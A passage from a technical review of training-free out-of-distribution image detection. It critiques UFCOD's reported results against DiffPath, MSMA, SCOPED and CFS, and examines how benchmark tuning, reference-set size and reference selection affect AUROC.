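2. Let the network predict the noise at each level, and reduce the predictions to path energy and dynamics energy, the two sums of squares from the previous section.
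3. Do the same for the reference images: 150 for CIFAR-10, 100 for SVHN and 80 for CelebA, all chosen from a larger pool.
4. Compute a soft-minimum distance from the new image's two energies to those of the references.
5. Rescale the result using the mean and spread of the reference scores.

If f is the new image's pair of energies and fᵢ are those of the references, the soft-minimum distance is

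s(f) = −T · log ∑ᵢ exp(−‖f − fᵢ‖ / T)

The temperature T controls how many references matter. As T approaches zero, s becomes the distance to the nearest reference. When T is very large, s ranks inputs by their average distance to all references. Li and colleagues use T = 0.5, so one reference at distance 1 gives a score of 1, while ten at that distance give 1 − 0.5 · log 10, or about −0.15. An input close to many references therefore looks more normal than one equally close to a single reference, which makes the score less sensitive to one odd reference.

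### Results on the 12 pairs

The table compares UFCOD with DiffPath and MSMA, an older detector that records the size of the noise predictions at ten levels. MSMA needs a separate diffusion model for each ID dataset. The DiffPath and MSMA results are from Heng and colleagues, and the group averages are calculated from the results for individual pairs.

| Pairs | UFCOD | DiffPath | MSMA, one model per ID set |
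|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 as ID (4) | 0.836 | 0.830 | 0.890 |
| SVHN as ID (4) | 0.979 | 0.963 | 0.987 |
| CelebA as ID (4) | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.958 |
| All 12 | 0.937 | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| The 6 that include CelebA | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.971 |
| The 6 that don't | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.918 |

UFCOD's score is impressive for so few references, but its lead over DiffPath is tiny and comes entirely from pairs that include CelebA. When both datasets are new to the backbone, as they would be for the clinic, the two detectors tie and MSMA does better. MSMA trains on tens of thousands of ID images, so its lead suggests how much performance a clinic gives up by using a frozen model.

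Li and colleagues write that UFCOD is best on 7 of the 12 pairs. Their main table shows it best on five, tied on one and behind DiffPath on six. Several other figures also differ between parts of the paper:

| ID and OOD set | Main table | Density comparison | Discussion in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.881 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.968 | 0.904 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.558 | 0.774 |
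| CIFAR-10, Textures | 0.883 | – | 0.954 |

The main table is probably the correct version, because its averages for CIFAR-10 and SVHN match the text, and the near-OOD limitations section also uses 0.547. The Textures discrepancy matters because the text presents the result as a win over DiffPath's 0.923, whereas 0.883 is a loss. Most of these discrepancies are much larger than the 0.006 difference in average AUROC between UFCOD and DiffPath. The main table also gives no spread across random seeds, so even consistent figures wouldn't show whether that difference is more than chance.

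### Comparisons with models trained on the right domain

Apart from DiffPath, the baselines in the main table were all trained on CIFAR-10, even for the eight pairs where SVHN or CelebA is the ID set. Training on CIFAR-10 gives a detector no basis for accepting digits or faces as normal. The low averages of these baselines, between 0.479 and 0.594, show that they don't transfer between domains. UFCOD's large lead over them therefore can't establish how it compares with a detector trained on each pair's ID set.

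In an appendix, Li and colleagues give results for baselines trained on SVHN and CelebA, which allow a fairer comparison using their own data. LMD masks part of an image and measures how well a diffusion model fills it in. When SVHN is both the ID set and the training set, LMD beats UFCOD on all four pairs. Density of States Estimation (DoSE) fits a density to statistics from a generative model, and its average over the 12 pairs rises from 0.585 to 0.709 when each ID set has its own model.

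Even 0.709 seems much too low. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, Li and colleagues got 0.040 for DoSE, even though it was trained on CIFAR-10, while Heng and colleagues list 0.955 for the same pair. In the main table, DoSE's results are within 0.023 of plain likelihood's on every pair. DoSE is meant to correct likelihood's tendency to be too high for some OOD images, so the rerun may have left out the density step. The MSMA rerun is also suspect, because with a separate model for each ID set it averages 0.399, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.945 in the earlier paper.

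The earlier figures are therefore a better basis for comparison. On the nine pairs that exclude Textures, the only ones with DoSE results, UFCOD averages 0.933, DoSE 0.928 and DiffPath 0.918. On all 12 pairs, MSMA averages 0.945, slightly better than UFCOD's 0.937. UFCOD thus roughly matches good detectors that train a new model for each domain. This result is useful, but more modest than the main table suggests.

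Li and colleagues also claim about a 500-fold improvement in sample efficiency (50,000 divided by 100). This compares the numbers of samples the methods used, which may be more than they needed. DiffPath also has a frozen backbone and uses its ID samples only to fit a density to six numbers. It might work nearly as well with a simpler density and far fewer images.

### Where the performance comes from

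Li and colleagues ran ablations, which change one part of a method at a time. As the previous section described, the two squared features beat both the first and third moments and the full set of six. With CIFAR-10 and SVHN as the ID sets, the squared features, one path and one dynamics, gave an average AUROC of 0.908, compared with 0.770 for the three path features and 0.807 for the three dynamics features. The third moments performed at about chance level on CIFAR-10, at 0.501, but gave 0.808 on SVHN.

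Temperature mattered less. Averaged over the same two ID sets, weighting references equally gave 0.878, T = 1 gave 0.890 and T = 0.5 gave 0.893. Results varied by less than 5% for T between 0.1 and 20, so a user with no OOD images to tune on could pick a temperature within a wide range without much risk.

The third ablation concerns the claim in the paper's title, *Geometry over Density*. Li and colleagues argue that distances to references transfer across domains better than density estimates do. They compared four scores on four dataset pairs:

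| Score | Features | Their label | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 6 | Density | 0.839 |
| Nearest neighbours | 6 | Geometry | 0.837 |
| Mahalanobis | 6 | Geometry | 0.845 |
| Soft minimum | 2 | Geometry | 0.869 |

The soft minimum's lead here could be due entirely to its features. It is the only score that uses the two squared features, and reducing six features to two raised AUROC by 0.034 in the feature ablation, which is more than that lead. On the same six features, the density score falls between the two geometric ones.

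A further, mathematical objection is that the soft minimum ranks inputs exactly as one kind of kernel density estimate does. This estimate places a small bump of shape exp(−distance/T) on each reference and adds up the bumps. The estimated density at f is then a constant times the sum inside the soft-minimum formula, so the soft minimum is −T times the log of that density, plus a constant. The Mahalanobis score likewise gives the same ranking as a single Gaussian density. UFCOD is a density method in two dimensions, and having so few dimensions is a more plausible reason why it works with 100 samples.

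### Whether unfamiliar images have higher energy

Li and colleagues' argument that unfamiliar images have higher energy assumes a model trained on the ID data. In their experiments, the model was trained on the ID data only when CelebA is the ID set. As the previous section noted, CelebA has the highest path energy of the three ID sets, whereas the argument would suggest the lowest. Dynamics energy follows the same order, at 2.78 for CelebA, 2.15 for CIFAR-10 and 1.89 for SVHN.

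A short calculation shows why familiar images needn't have small predictions. On its own training data, an ideal network predicts the average noise consistent with each noisy image. For such a prediction, and for noise with d entries,

average squared size of the prediction = d − average squared error

With d = 3,072 and an error of 10% of the noise energy, the prediction's squared size averages 2,765. At 5% error, the average rises to 2,918. Better predictions are therefore larger on familiar data. CelebA's energies may be so high because smooth, similar faces should be relatively easy to denoise. The equation doesn't hold for unfamiliar images, so their energies could be higher or lower. The theory behind DiffPath doesn't predict a direction either.

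UFCOD can handle either direction, but the published averages make some of its results surprising. With CelebA as ID and SVHN as OOD, AUROC is 1.000, yet on both energies the SVHN average is less than 0.8 CelebA standard deviations from the CelebA average. Bell-shaped distributions with these averages and spreads would ordinarily overlap heavily. Near-perfect separation would require the two datasets to occupy different parts of the same region, for instance because the two energies are related differently in each. Averages and standard deviations can't show whether they do.

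### SCOPED and comparisons on a shared backbone

Other detectors use the same kind of backbone differently. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, compare the squared gradient of the log-density with its curvature:

R(x) = ‖gradient‖² / curvature

The curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes around x. Averaged over data that follow the density, the numerator and denominator are equal. For Gaussian data with mean zero and variance σ² in each of d directions, the ratio is ‖x‖²/(dσ²). With d = 3,072, typical samples have a ratio within about 3% of 1. The mean is the most likely point, but its ratio is 0, so it counts as abnormal. This is useful because an image can have a high likelihood and still look nothing like a typical sample.

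For real images the usual ratio can differ from 1, so SCOPED fits a density to the ratios of ID samples and flags unusual values. It does this at two noise levels and keeps the more abnormal result. With the CelebA model from the DiffPath work, SCOPED averages 0.892 on the nine pairs without Textures. That is below DiffPath's 0.918 and UFCOD's 0.933, but SCOPED needs two network evaluations and two derivative computations per image, while the others need ten network evaluations.

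Comparing published averages can still mislead, because the papers differ in preprocessing, noise levels and sometimes the diffusion model itself. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots*, reran several detectors on the same 12 pairs with these things held equal. They also introduced a detector called Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS), which ignores the network's final noise prediction. It adds a little noise to the image, runs the network once and records the activity of two blocks inside it. For each channel of each block, it stores the mean and standard deviation across the image. If zⱼ are these numbers for a new image, and μⱼ and vⱼ are their means and variances over the ID samples, the score for a block is

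S(x) = (1/D) ∑ⱼ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / vⱼ

where D is the number of values for that block. CFS averages the scores of the two blocks. Each block score is a Mahalanobis score that ignores correlations. The table gives average AUROC for two families of diffusion model, known as improved diffusion and EDM, in that order.

| Detector | Models trained on CIFAR-10 | Models trained on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | 0.778 / 0.792 | 0.829 / 0.776 |
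| MSMA | 0.792 / 0.796 | 0.881 / 0.790 |
| CFS | 0.887 / 0.916 | 0.908 / 0.928 |

DiffPath does much worse here than its published 0.931, possibly in part because Rouzoumka and colleagues simplified it. Their version reduces each noise prediction to a single number before computing the six features, and fits one Gaussian without correlations instead of the original's mixture. The table is therefore better evidence for CFS than against DiffPath. MSMA also falls well below its published 0.945 when it uses one model for all ID sets, which suggests that its original result depended on having a model for each domain. UFCOD wasn't tested, so nobody has yet shown how it would do under these conditions.

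With CFS, Rouzoumka and colleagues also tested more directly whether 100 samples are enough. Using the CIFAR-10 models, they estimated the means and variances from 100, 500 and 1,000 ID images and from the full set, averaging over three random seeds. AUROC for the two model families was 0.887 and 0.918 with 100 images, and 0.887 and 0.916 with the full set. This makes sense because the score needs only one mean and one variance per coordinate. For Gaussian data, 100 samples determine a variance to within about 14%, and these errors partly average out over many coordinates.

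A nearest-neighbour score on the same CFS features did better, at 0.910 and 0.950. The 100-image test used only the simpler score, so a clinic couldn't assume that the nearest-neighbour score would still do better with a small reference set.

### Whether tuning on OOD test data inflates the results

Every detector in this section has settings, such as a temperature, a noise level or a number of clusters. If developers choose them by benchmark AUROC, the reported result will be too optimistic for a user whose OOD inputs are unknown. According to Barkley and colleagues, DiffPath's settings were chosen this way, while SCOPED's noise levels were chosen from ID data alone. UFCOD may have the same problem as DiffPath, because Li and colleagues describe T = 0.5 as empirically optimal and their ablations use the same datasets as their main results.

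SCOPED's results suggest how large the effect could be. A version with one fixed noise level averages 0.884 on the nine pairs. Barkley and colleagues also report an "oracle" that uses the best noise level for each pair, which no real user could know. The oracle averages 0.944, and it raises the score on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.460 to 0.768. Choosing a single setting separately for each pair can therefore change the score by ten times the difference between UFCOD and DiffPath.

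UFCOD uses the same temperature and noise levels for all 12 pairs, so it can adapt much less to each pair. The size of the effect also varies by method. CFS picks its two blocks by a rule that needs no OOD data. With the improved-diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, this rule scored 0.886, compared with 0.895 for the best pair of blocks chosen in hindsight.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured this kind of inflation. They fitted a detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. Then they refitted it only on other OOD datasets and tested it on the same images. The inflation is the drop in AUROC between the two tests. Testing on unseen images from the same OOD dataset doesn't reveal it, because a detector can learn to recognise that dataset without getting better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. They also tested a milder practice that is common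 in the field, where one constant is chosen on the benchmark's OOD validation dataset and then used on every test set.

| What the detector fits | Inflation on ImageNet | Inflation on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One constant, on a designated validation set | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| One constant, on the target OOD set | +0.52 | +1.53 |
| Weights for 13 summary statistics | +1.94 | +4.80 |
| Weights for all embedding coordinates | +7.26 | +19.82 |

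These figures are in hundredths of AUROC. For a detector that fits a weighted sum, Lee and Kang derive a formula for the inflation, measured in standard deviations of the score:

inflation = L · (1 − cos θ)

L is the distance from the ID data to the target OOD data, and θ is the angle between that direction and the average direction of the other OOD datasets. If all OOD data lay in the same direction, θ would be zero and tuning on one dataset would do no harm. For the 13 summary statistics, L is 1.61 and cos θ is 0.891, so L(1 − cos θ) is 0.18. For 13 random combinations of embedding coordinates, L is only 0.55, but cos θ is 0.403, so L(1 − cos θ) is 0.33.

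UFCOD fits no such weights, so the large figures in the last row don't apply to it. Its temperature is more like the single constant in the second row. Inflation of 0.005 to 0.015 could account for its 0.006 lead over DiffPath, but not for an average above 0.9. The analogy is loose, since Lee and Kang tested classifiers trained with labels, not diffusion models, and DiffPath's own figure may be inflated too.

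### The near-OOD failure

UFCOD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is 0.547, barely above chance. DiffPath's features give 0.538 on the same pair with an untrained network, so training the diffusion model seems to have contributed almost nothing here.

Li and colleagues say that the two energies capture coarse differences, such as faces versus digits, but miss finer ones. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common, although they describe CIFAR-100 as containing all of CIFAR-10's classes, an overlap that would make the task partly impossible. Reducing the predictions to two numbers may have slightly worsened detection, since the scores with six features reached 0.586 to 0.593 on this pair in the density comparison, against 0.558 for the soft minimum.

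Other detectors with a CelebA backbone do little better. DiffPath scores 0.590, SCOPED 0.477 and CFS about 0.60 to 0.62. MSMA, which uses a model trained on CIFAR-10, gets only 0.615. These detectors differ in their features, scores and number of ID samples, so a larger reference set is unlikely to solve the problem.

The images do contain enough information for better detection. In a test that combined CIFAR-100 with another near-OOD dataset, Heng and colleagues list an AUROC of 0.907 for nearest neighbours on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.607 for DiffPath. They suggest that learning to tell classes apart forces a network to represent fine details that an image generator doesn't need to separate. This explanation fits their other near-OOD test less well. With 200 ImageNet classes as the ID set and an ImageNet diffusion model, DiffPath scored 0.845, while the best of four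 classifier-based detectors scored 0.818.

A classifier trained on 50,000 labelled images doesn't help the clinic, but freezing the backbone isn't the cause. In a later study, Barkley and colleagues got much better near-OOD results using frozen embeddings from a general-purpose vision model.

In the clinic, a diffusion model trained on faces might therefore flag a chest X-ray but would probably miss a fundus photograph with an unfamiliar disease. Heng and colleagues warn that models trained on natural images may not suit medical ones. Resolution is another obstacle, because UFCOD's experiments all use images of 32 by 32 pixels, and many small retinal lesions would disappear at that size.

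## Experiments that vary the number of samples

UFCOD's main results use one reference-set size per domain, so they don't show whether 30 images would have done as well, or 1,000 much better. Finding out requires measuring AUROC with different numbers of ID samples while keeping the backbone and the score fixed. Several papers have done this, but in some of them the backbone had already been trained on the full ID training set, which makes small reference sets look better than they would for the clinic.

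### Storing 1% of ImageNet

Sun and colleagues drew random subsets of 1%, 10% and 50% of ImageNet's training images and used them as references for the nearest-neighbour score. The full set has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, so the 1% subset has over 12,800 images, or about 13 per class. They tested on four far-OOD datasets: one of plants and animals, two of scenes, and one of textures.

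They scaled k with the subset size, from 1,000 for the full set to 500, 100 and 10 for the smaller ones. This keeps k/n at about 0.08%, so the score always estimates the radius of the ball around an input that holds 0.08% of the ID data. They also tried other values of k between 1 and 5,000. The best were 1,000 for the full set and 10 for the 1% subset, as the scaling rule predicts.

| Training of the backbone | Stored images | FPR95 | AUROC |
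|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 12,800 | 54.3% | 0.846 |
| Standard classifier | 1.28 million | 54.7% | 0.844 |
| Contrastive (pulls images of a class together) | 12,800 | 39.2% | 0.906 |
| Contrastive (pulls images of a class together) | 1.28 million | 38.5% | 0.909 |

Discarding 99% of the references lowered AUROC by about 0.004 for the contrastive backbone and left it unchanged for the standard one. Ten neighbours do about as well as 1,000 because the score is the distance to the kth neighbour, which is less sensitive to sampling error than the share of data within that distance. With k = 10, the estimated share has a relative error of about 1/√10, or 32%, compared with 3% for k = 1,000. But in d effective dimensions the share grows with distance r as rᵈ, so for d = 10 a 32% error in the share is only about a 3% error in the distance.

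Sun and colleagues had trained both backbones on all 1.28 million images, so the experiment measures how many embeddings a detector needs to store, which affects speed and memory. It provides little evidence about how many images someone must collect. Even the smallest subset is 128 times the size of the clinic's collection. The clinic couldn't follow the scaling rule either, since 0.08% of 100 photographs is less than one.

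### From 50,000 images down to 50

*Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) included much smaller samples. It gave four detectors between 0.1% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and between 1% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training set. Each training set has 50,000 images, so the smallest subsets were 50 and 500 images, or five per class. AUROC is averaged over two near-OOD and four far-OOD datasets.

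| Detector | ID set | 5 per class | 50 per class | 500 per class | 5,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 0.082 | 0.889 | 0.917 | 0.922 |
| ViM | CIFAR-10 | 0.764 | 0.887 | 0.917 | 0.919 |
| NAC | CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.931 | 0.897 | 0.871 |
| KAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.932 | 0.939 | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| Nearest neighbours | CIFAR-100 | 0.270 | 0.801 | 0.817 | – |
| ViM | CIFAR-100 | 0.671 | 0.788 | 0.795 | – |
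| NAC | CIFAR-100 | 0.810 | 0.817 | 0.808 | – |
| KAN | CIFAR-100 | 0.814 | 0.831 | 0.834 | – |

A shortage of samples probably doesn't explain the 0.082 for nearest neighbours, because I would expect a detector that lacks information to score closer to 0.5.

The ranking is almost completely reversed, and flipping the sign of the score would give 0.918. The likely cause is the value of k. Canevaro and colleagues changed only the dataset size, and Sun and colleagues had used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. If k stayed at 50, the score with 50 references was the distance to the farthest one. An ID image inside a tight cluster is far from the class on the opposite side, while an OOD input between the clusters is only moderately far from everything.

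The four-point example from the first section behaves similarly with k = 4 instead of 1. The OOD point (0, 0) gets the lowest score of the five inputs, 4.12, while the ID points score 8.06 and 9.22. AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5 with the same references. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore good evidence against leaving k at a default, but weak evidence against nearest neighbours with 50 images. A safe k is well below the number of references in the smallest group of normal images.

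NAC checks whether an input puts the network's neurons into states that ID data often produce. On CIFAR-10, it performs best with 500 images, and its score is 0.06 lower with 50,000. Canevaro and colleagues report that it works best with about 2% of the training data, so its settings probably suit that size. If the settings are fixed, a curve of performance against sample size therefore partly reflects how well they suit each size.

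ViM's performance declines more smoothly. It combines the classifier's output with the size of the embedding's component outside the main directions of ID variation, and 50 images are too few to estimate many of those directions.

Canevaro and colleagues' KAN detector lost only 0.009 when the number of images fell from 50,000 to 50. It trains a small Kolmogorov–Arnold network on the embeddings. Each connection in this network is an adjustable curve that takes a single number as input, and a training sample changes the curve only near that sample's value. To score an input, the detector compares the trained network with an untrained copy. If most curves are unchanged at the input's values, no ID sample had similar values, and the detector classifies the input as OOD.

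Because each curve has one input, the samples only have to cover a line, which takes fewer samples than covering a space with more dimensions. But separate curves can't represent which values occur together, so Canevaro and colleagues split the ID data into groups and train one network per group. On the full CIFAR-10 set, AUROC was 0.461 with one group and 0.941 with ten.

The small loss is impressive, but the result depends on more than 50 images. The backbone was trained on all 50,000, and Canevaro and colleagues tuned the settings on the benchmark's validation data. The KAN detector is also lightly trained, so its curve doesn't show how a training-free score would change with the number of samples.

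### UFCOD's curve and the 97% figure

UFCOD's diffusion model was trained only on CelebA, not on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, which is closer to the clinic's situation. Li and colleagues report that AUROC rises rapidly from 10 to 100 reference images, then levels off. At 100 images, UFCOD reaches "97% of full-data performance".

A ratio of AUROCs overstates how much performance a detector keeps, because random guessing already scores 0.5. If the AUROC with full data is 0.95, then 97% of that is about 0.92. The margin over chance falls from 0.45 to 0.42, so the detector keeps 94% of it. The share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 5% to 7.9%, an increase of more than half. Random guessing would score 53% of the full-data AUROC. The distortion is worse for weak detectors. If full data gives 0.60, a detector that keeps 97% of the AUROC keeps only 82% of the margin.

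If the 97% applies to UFCOD's average of 0.937 over the 12 dataset pairs, full data would give about 0.966. That difference of 0.029 is nearly five times UFCOD's lead over DiffPath. Returns diminish after 100 images, but the remaining gain could still matter to a user who can easily collect more.

The sample sizes on the curve are also counts of stored references, which Li and colleagues normally choose from a larger pool, so a clinic with exactly 100 photographs might do slightly worse than the curve suggests. UFCOD's score uses the ten nearest references. With only ten stored, it uses all of them and cannot separate local structure from the overall average, which may exaggerate the curve's rise at the low end.

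The different reference-set sizes for the three ID sets don't show how many references each domain needs. Li and colleagues assign fewer references to larger datasets, but the number of points needed to represent a dataset depends directly on its spread in the feature space, not on its size. CelebA has the largest spread and gets the fewest references. Detection on CelebA is still nearly perfect, perhaps because the OOD sets are so unlike faces that sparse coverage is enough.

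Two results from earlier sections are consistent with performance levelling off after a small number of samples. CFS gained nothing beyond 100 images, and Bergman and colleagues' detector worked well with ten. The smallest set in the CFS test was 100 images, so the test can't show how few images are needed before performance starts to drop.

### A covariance from 60 sentences

The Mahalanobis score can need far more samples, as the theory section explains. Talur and colleagues tested this on requests to a voice assistant. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on five examples of each of 12 kinds of request, 60 sentences in all. They then kept the model fixed and changed only the number of sentences used to estimate the covariance. The OOD inputs were other kinds of request, which are near-OOD if the term refers to inputs that differ only in meaning.

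AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.989 when the covariance was estimated from about 30,000 sentences rather than the 60 sentences. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID requests, the share of OOD requests let through fell from 75% to 5%. About 400 sentences were enough for most of the improvement. That is fewer than the embedding's 768 dimensions, so the covariance still had no ordinary inverse, and the useful variation must have occupied far fewer than 768 directions.

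So five examples per class had produced usable embeddings, and the covariance estimate was limiting performance. Talur and colleagues turned to shrinkage because a real user would not have 30,000 sentences. With the same 60 sentences, shrinkage raised AUROC to 0.944, closing about two thirds of the gap. They repeated the comparison with ten examples per class and on other datasets. Each cell in the table gives AUROC with five and then ten examples per class.

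| Dataset | Classes | Total samples | Uncorrected | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, merged classes | 3 | 15 / 30 | 0.714 / 0.872 | 0.949 / 0.965 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 25 / 50 | 0.766 / 0.853 | 0.902 / 0.907 |
| ROSTD | 12 | 60 / 120 | 0.851 / 0.944 | 0.944 / 0.974 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 750 / 1,500 | 0.943 / 0.961 | 0.948 / 0.961 |

Doubling the examples raised the uncorrected score by up to 0.158, but the corrected one by at most 0.030. Much of the apparent need for data was really a need for a better estimator. (These comparisons are less clean than the first one, because Talur and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa again for each number of examples, so the embeddings changed too.)

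With shrinkage, the Mahalanobis score is competitive with the energy score but not clearly better. The energy score uses only the classifier's outputs and needs no covariance estimate. On ROSTD with five examples per class, it reached 0.939, which differs from the Mahalanobis result by 0.005. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation between repeats, which was about 0.03 for both methods.

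### When extra shots also train the model

More examples don't always improve OOD detection. *Beyond Raw Similarity* tested MM-Log, a detector built on CLIP, which places images and text in a shared embedding space. The ID data were ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the range of 1 to 32 shots (labelled images per class) meant 1,000 to 32,000 images in total. Far-OOD detection was best at 1 and 16 shots, although classification kept improving up to 32. The same pattern appeared with a second, coarser version of CLIP.

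MM-Log compares an image with a short phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". It keeps a frozen version of the image and text embeddings, trains an adapted version of each, and adds together the four resulting image–text similarities. Gradient descent on the labelled ID images changes all of these similarities except the one between the two frozen embeddings.

An extra image therefore changes the embeddings. *Beyond Raw Similarity* attributes the uneven curve to a tension between classification and detection. In a training-free detector, an extra reference can lower AUROC, for instance by being close to some OOD inputs, but it can't change the embeddings.

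If MM-Log used 50 passes through the data at every sample size, its curve mixes the effect of more images with the effect of more training, and the training may matter more. With batches of 160 images, 50 passes take about 310 updates at 1 shot and 10,000 at 32 shots, which is 32 times as many.

Chance may also explain part of the pattern. Each point averages three training runs, and in the main far-OOD results the runs had a standard deviation of 0.008 in AUROC, so dips smaller than that mean little. The frozen similarity alone, which uses class names and no ID images, had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.957 for the full detector. Labelled images therefore added at most about 0.05, which leaves little room for a steep curve.

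### Why some curves flatten early

Small reference sets add noise to the score. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, derived its size for a detector based on the distance to the nearest class mean. If an input's assigned class has n references, the standard deviation of its score across different draws of those references is approximately

σ / √n

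where σ is the spread of that class in the direction of the input. The formula closely matched resampling experiments on frozen embeddings from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. Going from 25 to 100 references halves the noise, and halving it again takes 400.

A simple model shows how this produces a plateau. Suppose ID and OOD scores are bell-shaped, each with a natural standard deviation of 1, and their averages differ by Δ. Let the sampling noise have a variance of 10/n, so that it equals the natural variation at n = 10, and treat the noise as independent between inputs. Then

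AUROC = Φ( Δ / √(2 + 20/n) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| References per class | Δ = 2 (well separated) | Δ = 0.2 (barely separated) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.841 | 0.540 |
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.554 |
| 1,000 | 0.920 | 0.556 |
| Unlimited | 0.921 | 0.556 |

In the first column, going from 10 to 100 references adds 0.070, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.009. Once the sampling noise is small compared with the natural variation between images, removing the rest hardly changes the ranking.

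The second column resembles near-OOD detection with a backbone that barely separates in-distribution from OOD data, such as UFCOD on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The curve is flat almost from the start, at a level close to chance, so a plateau alone doesn't show that a detector has enough information. If a backbone separates near-OOD inputs by only a narrow gap, a nearest-neighbour curve should flatten later than for far-OOD inputs, because the reference samples must lie closer together than the gap. The existing curves barely test this, since Sun and colleagues and *Beyond Raw Similarity* use only far-OOD data, and Canevaro and colleagues average results over near-OOD and far-OOD data.

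The number of classes affects detectors differently. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ViM's losses vary with the number of images per class. With 500 images in total, it loses 0.03 on CIFAR-10 (50 per class) and 0.12 on CIFAR-100 (five per class). A covariance shared by all classes depends more on the total number of examples. With five examples per class, Talur and colleagues' uncorrected AUROC rises from 0.714 with 15 sentences to 0.943 with 750, although these results come from different datasets.

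Adding classes also makes the task harder. When Talur and colleagues increased the number of classes in CLINC150 from 3 to 20, the distance from an OOD request to the closest class mean fell by 20%, and with all 150 classes it fell by 37%. The shorter distance lowers the level at which a curve flattens, however many examples each class has.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the detector's complexity. UFCOD compares two numbers per image. For 768-dimensional embeddings, a full covariance has 295,296 separate entries, while keeping only the variances leaves 768. Without shrinkage, the full covariance is much harder to estimate from the clinic's 100 photographs than the simpler summaries are.

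The table collects the curves. Where a row lists several sample sizes, the AUROCs are in the same order. None of the curves comes from a training-free score used with a general-purpose vision model such as DINOv2 or CLIP, the combination the clinic would probably use.

| Detector and source | ID data | Total ID samples | Samples per class | OOD type | AUROC | Backbone's training on the ID data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
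| Nearest neighbours, contrastive backbone (Sun and colleagues) | ImageNet | 12,800; 1.28 million | 13; 1,280 | Far | 0.906; 0.909 | Full set |
| Nearest neighbours (Canevaro and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 50; 500; 50,000 | 5; 50; 5,000 | Near and far | 0.082 (probably due to k); 0.889; 0.922 | Full set |
| ViM (Canevaro and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 50; 500; 50,000 | 5; 50; 5,000 | Near and far | 0.764; 0.887; 0.919 | Full set |
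| KAN, lightly trained (Canevaro and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 50; 500; 50,000 | 5; 50; 5,000 | Near and far | 0.932; 0.939; 0.941 | Full set |
| UFCOD (Li and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, SVHN, CelebA | 10 to 100, then more | Labels not used | Mostly far | Rises to 97% of the full-data value at 100 | CelebA only |
| CFS, two diffusion models (Rouzoumka and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, SVHN, CelebA | 100; full set | Labels not used | Mostly far | 0.887 and 0.918; 0.887 and 0.916 | CIFAR-10 only |
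| Mahalanobis, uncorrected (Talur and colleagues) | ROSTD requests | 60; 30,000 (covariance only) | 5; about 2,500 | Near | 0.850; 0.989 | 60 sentences |
| Mahalanobis, shrinkage (Talur and colleagues) | ROSTD requests | 60; 120 | 5; 10 | Near | 0.944; 0.974 | The same 60 or 120 sentences |
| MM-Log, lightly trained (*Beyond Raw Similarity*) | ImageNet | 1,000 to 32,000 | 1 to 32 | Far | Up and down, best at 1 and 16 per class | The same labelled images |

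## Which samples are used: selection and chance

Two reference sets of the same size can produce different detectors. Someone with a large pool of ID images can choose which ones to store, while the clinic has to use whichever 100 photographs it has. The evidence suggests that careful selection improves AUROC only slightly over random selection, although a bad selection method can lower it considerably. Chance matters most for inputs near the alarm threshold, because a different 100 photographs might well put them on the other side.

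### Four ways to choose references

Facility location is named after the problem of placing warehouses close to customers. It looks for the reference set R, of a fixed size, that minimises the average distance from the N candidates to their nearest reference:

(1/N) ∑ₓ min ‖x − r‖, with r in R

Moser (2025) expresses the same idea in terms of similarity, choosing the references that maximize the sum of each candidate's similarity to its most similar reference. A new reference adds less to this total when there are already many, so a greedy algorithm that adds the candidate that raises the total most at each step reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

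K-Center minimises the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest reference, instead of the average distance. The greedy version, available in software such as Anomalib, repeatedly adds the candidate whose nearest reference is farthest away.

k-means++ picks candidates at random, with a probability proportional to the squared distance from the nearest existing reference. Herding adds whichever candidate brings the mean of the references closest to the mean of the pool.

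Suppose embeddings are single numbers and the pool has eight images, at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30. The first seven form two groups of ordinary photographs, and the last is an outlier, perhaps a badly overexposed photograph. The detector can store two of these images as references and uses the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. The last three columns give the scores of new inputs.

| Method | References | Average distance | Largest distance | ID input at 0.5 | OOD input at 6 | OOD input at 27 |
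|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 1, 12 | 3.0 | 18 | 0.5 | 5 | 15 |
| K-Center | 10, 30 | 4.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Herding | 10, 11 | 6.1 | 19 | 9.5 | 4 | 16 |

(The first two rows show the best possible pairs. The greedy versions can choose slightly different ones.)

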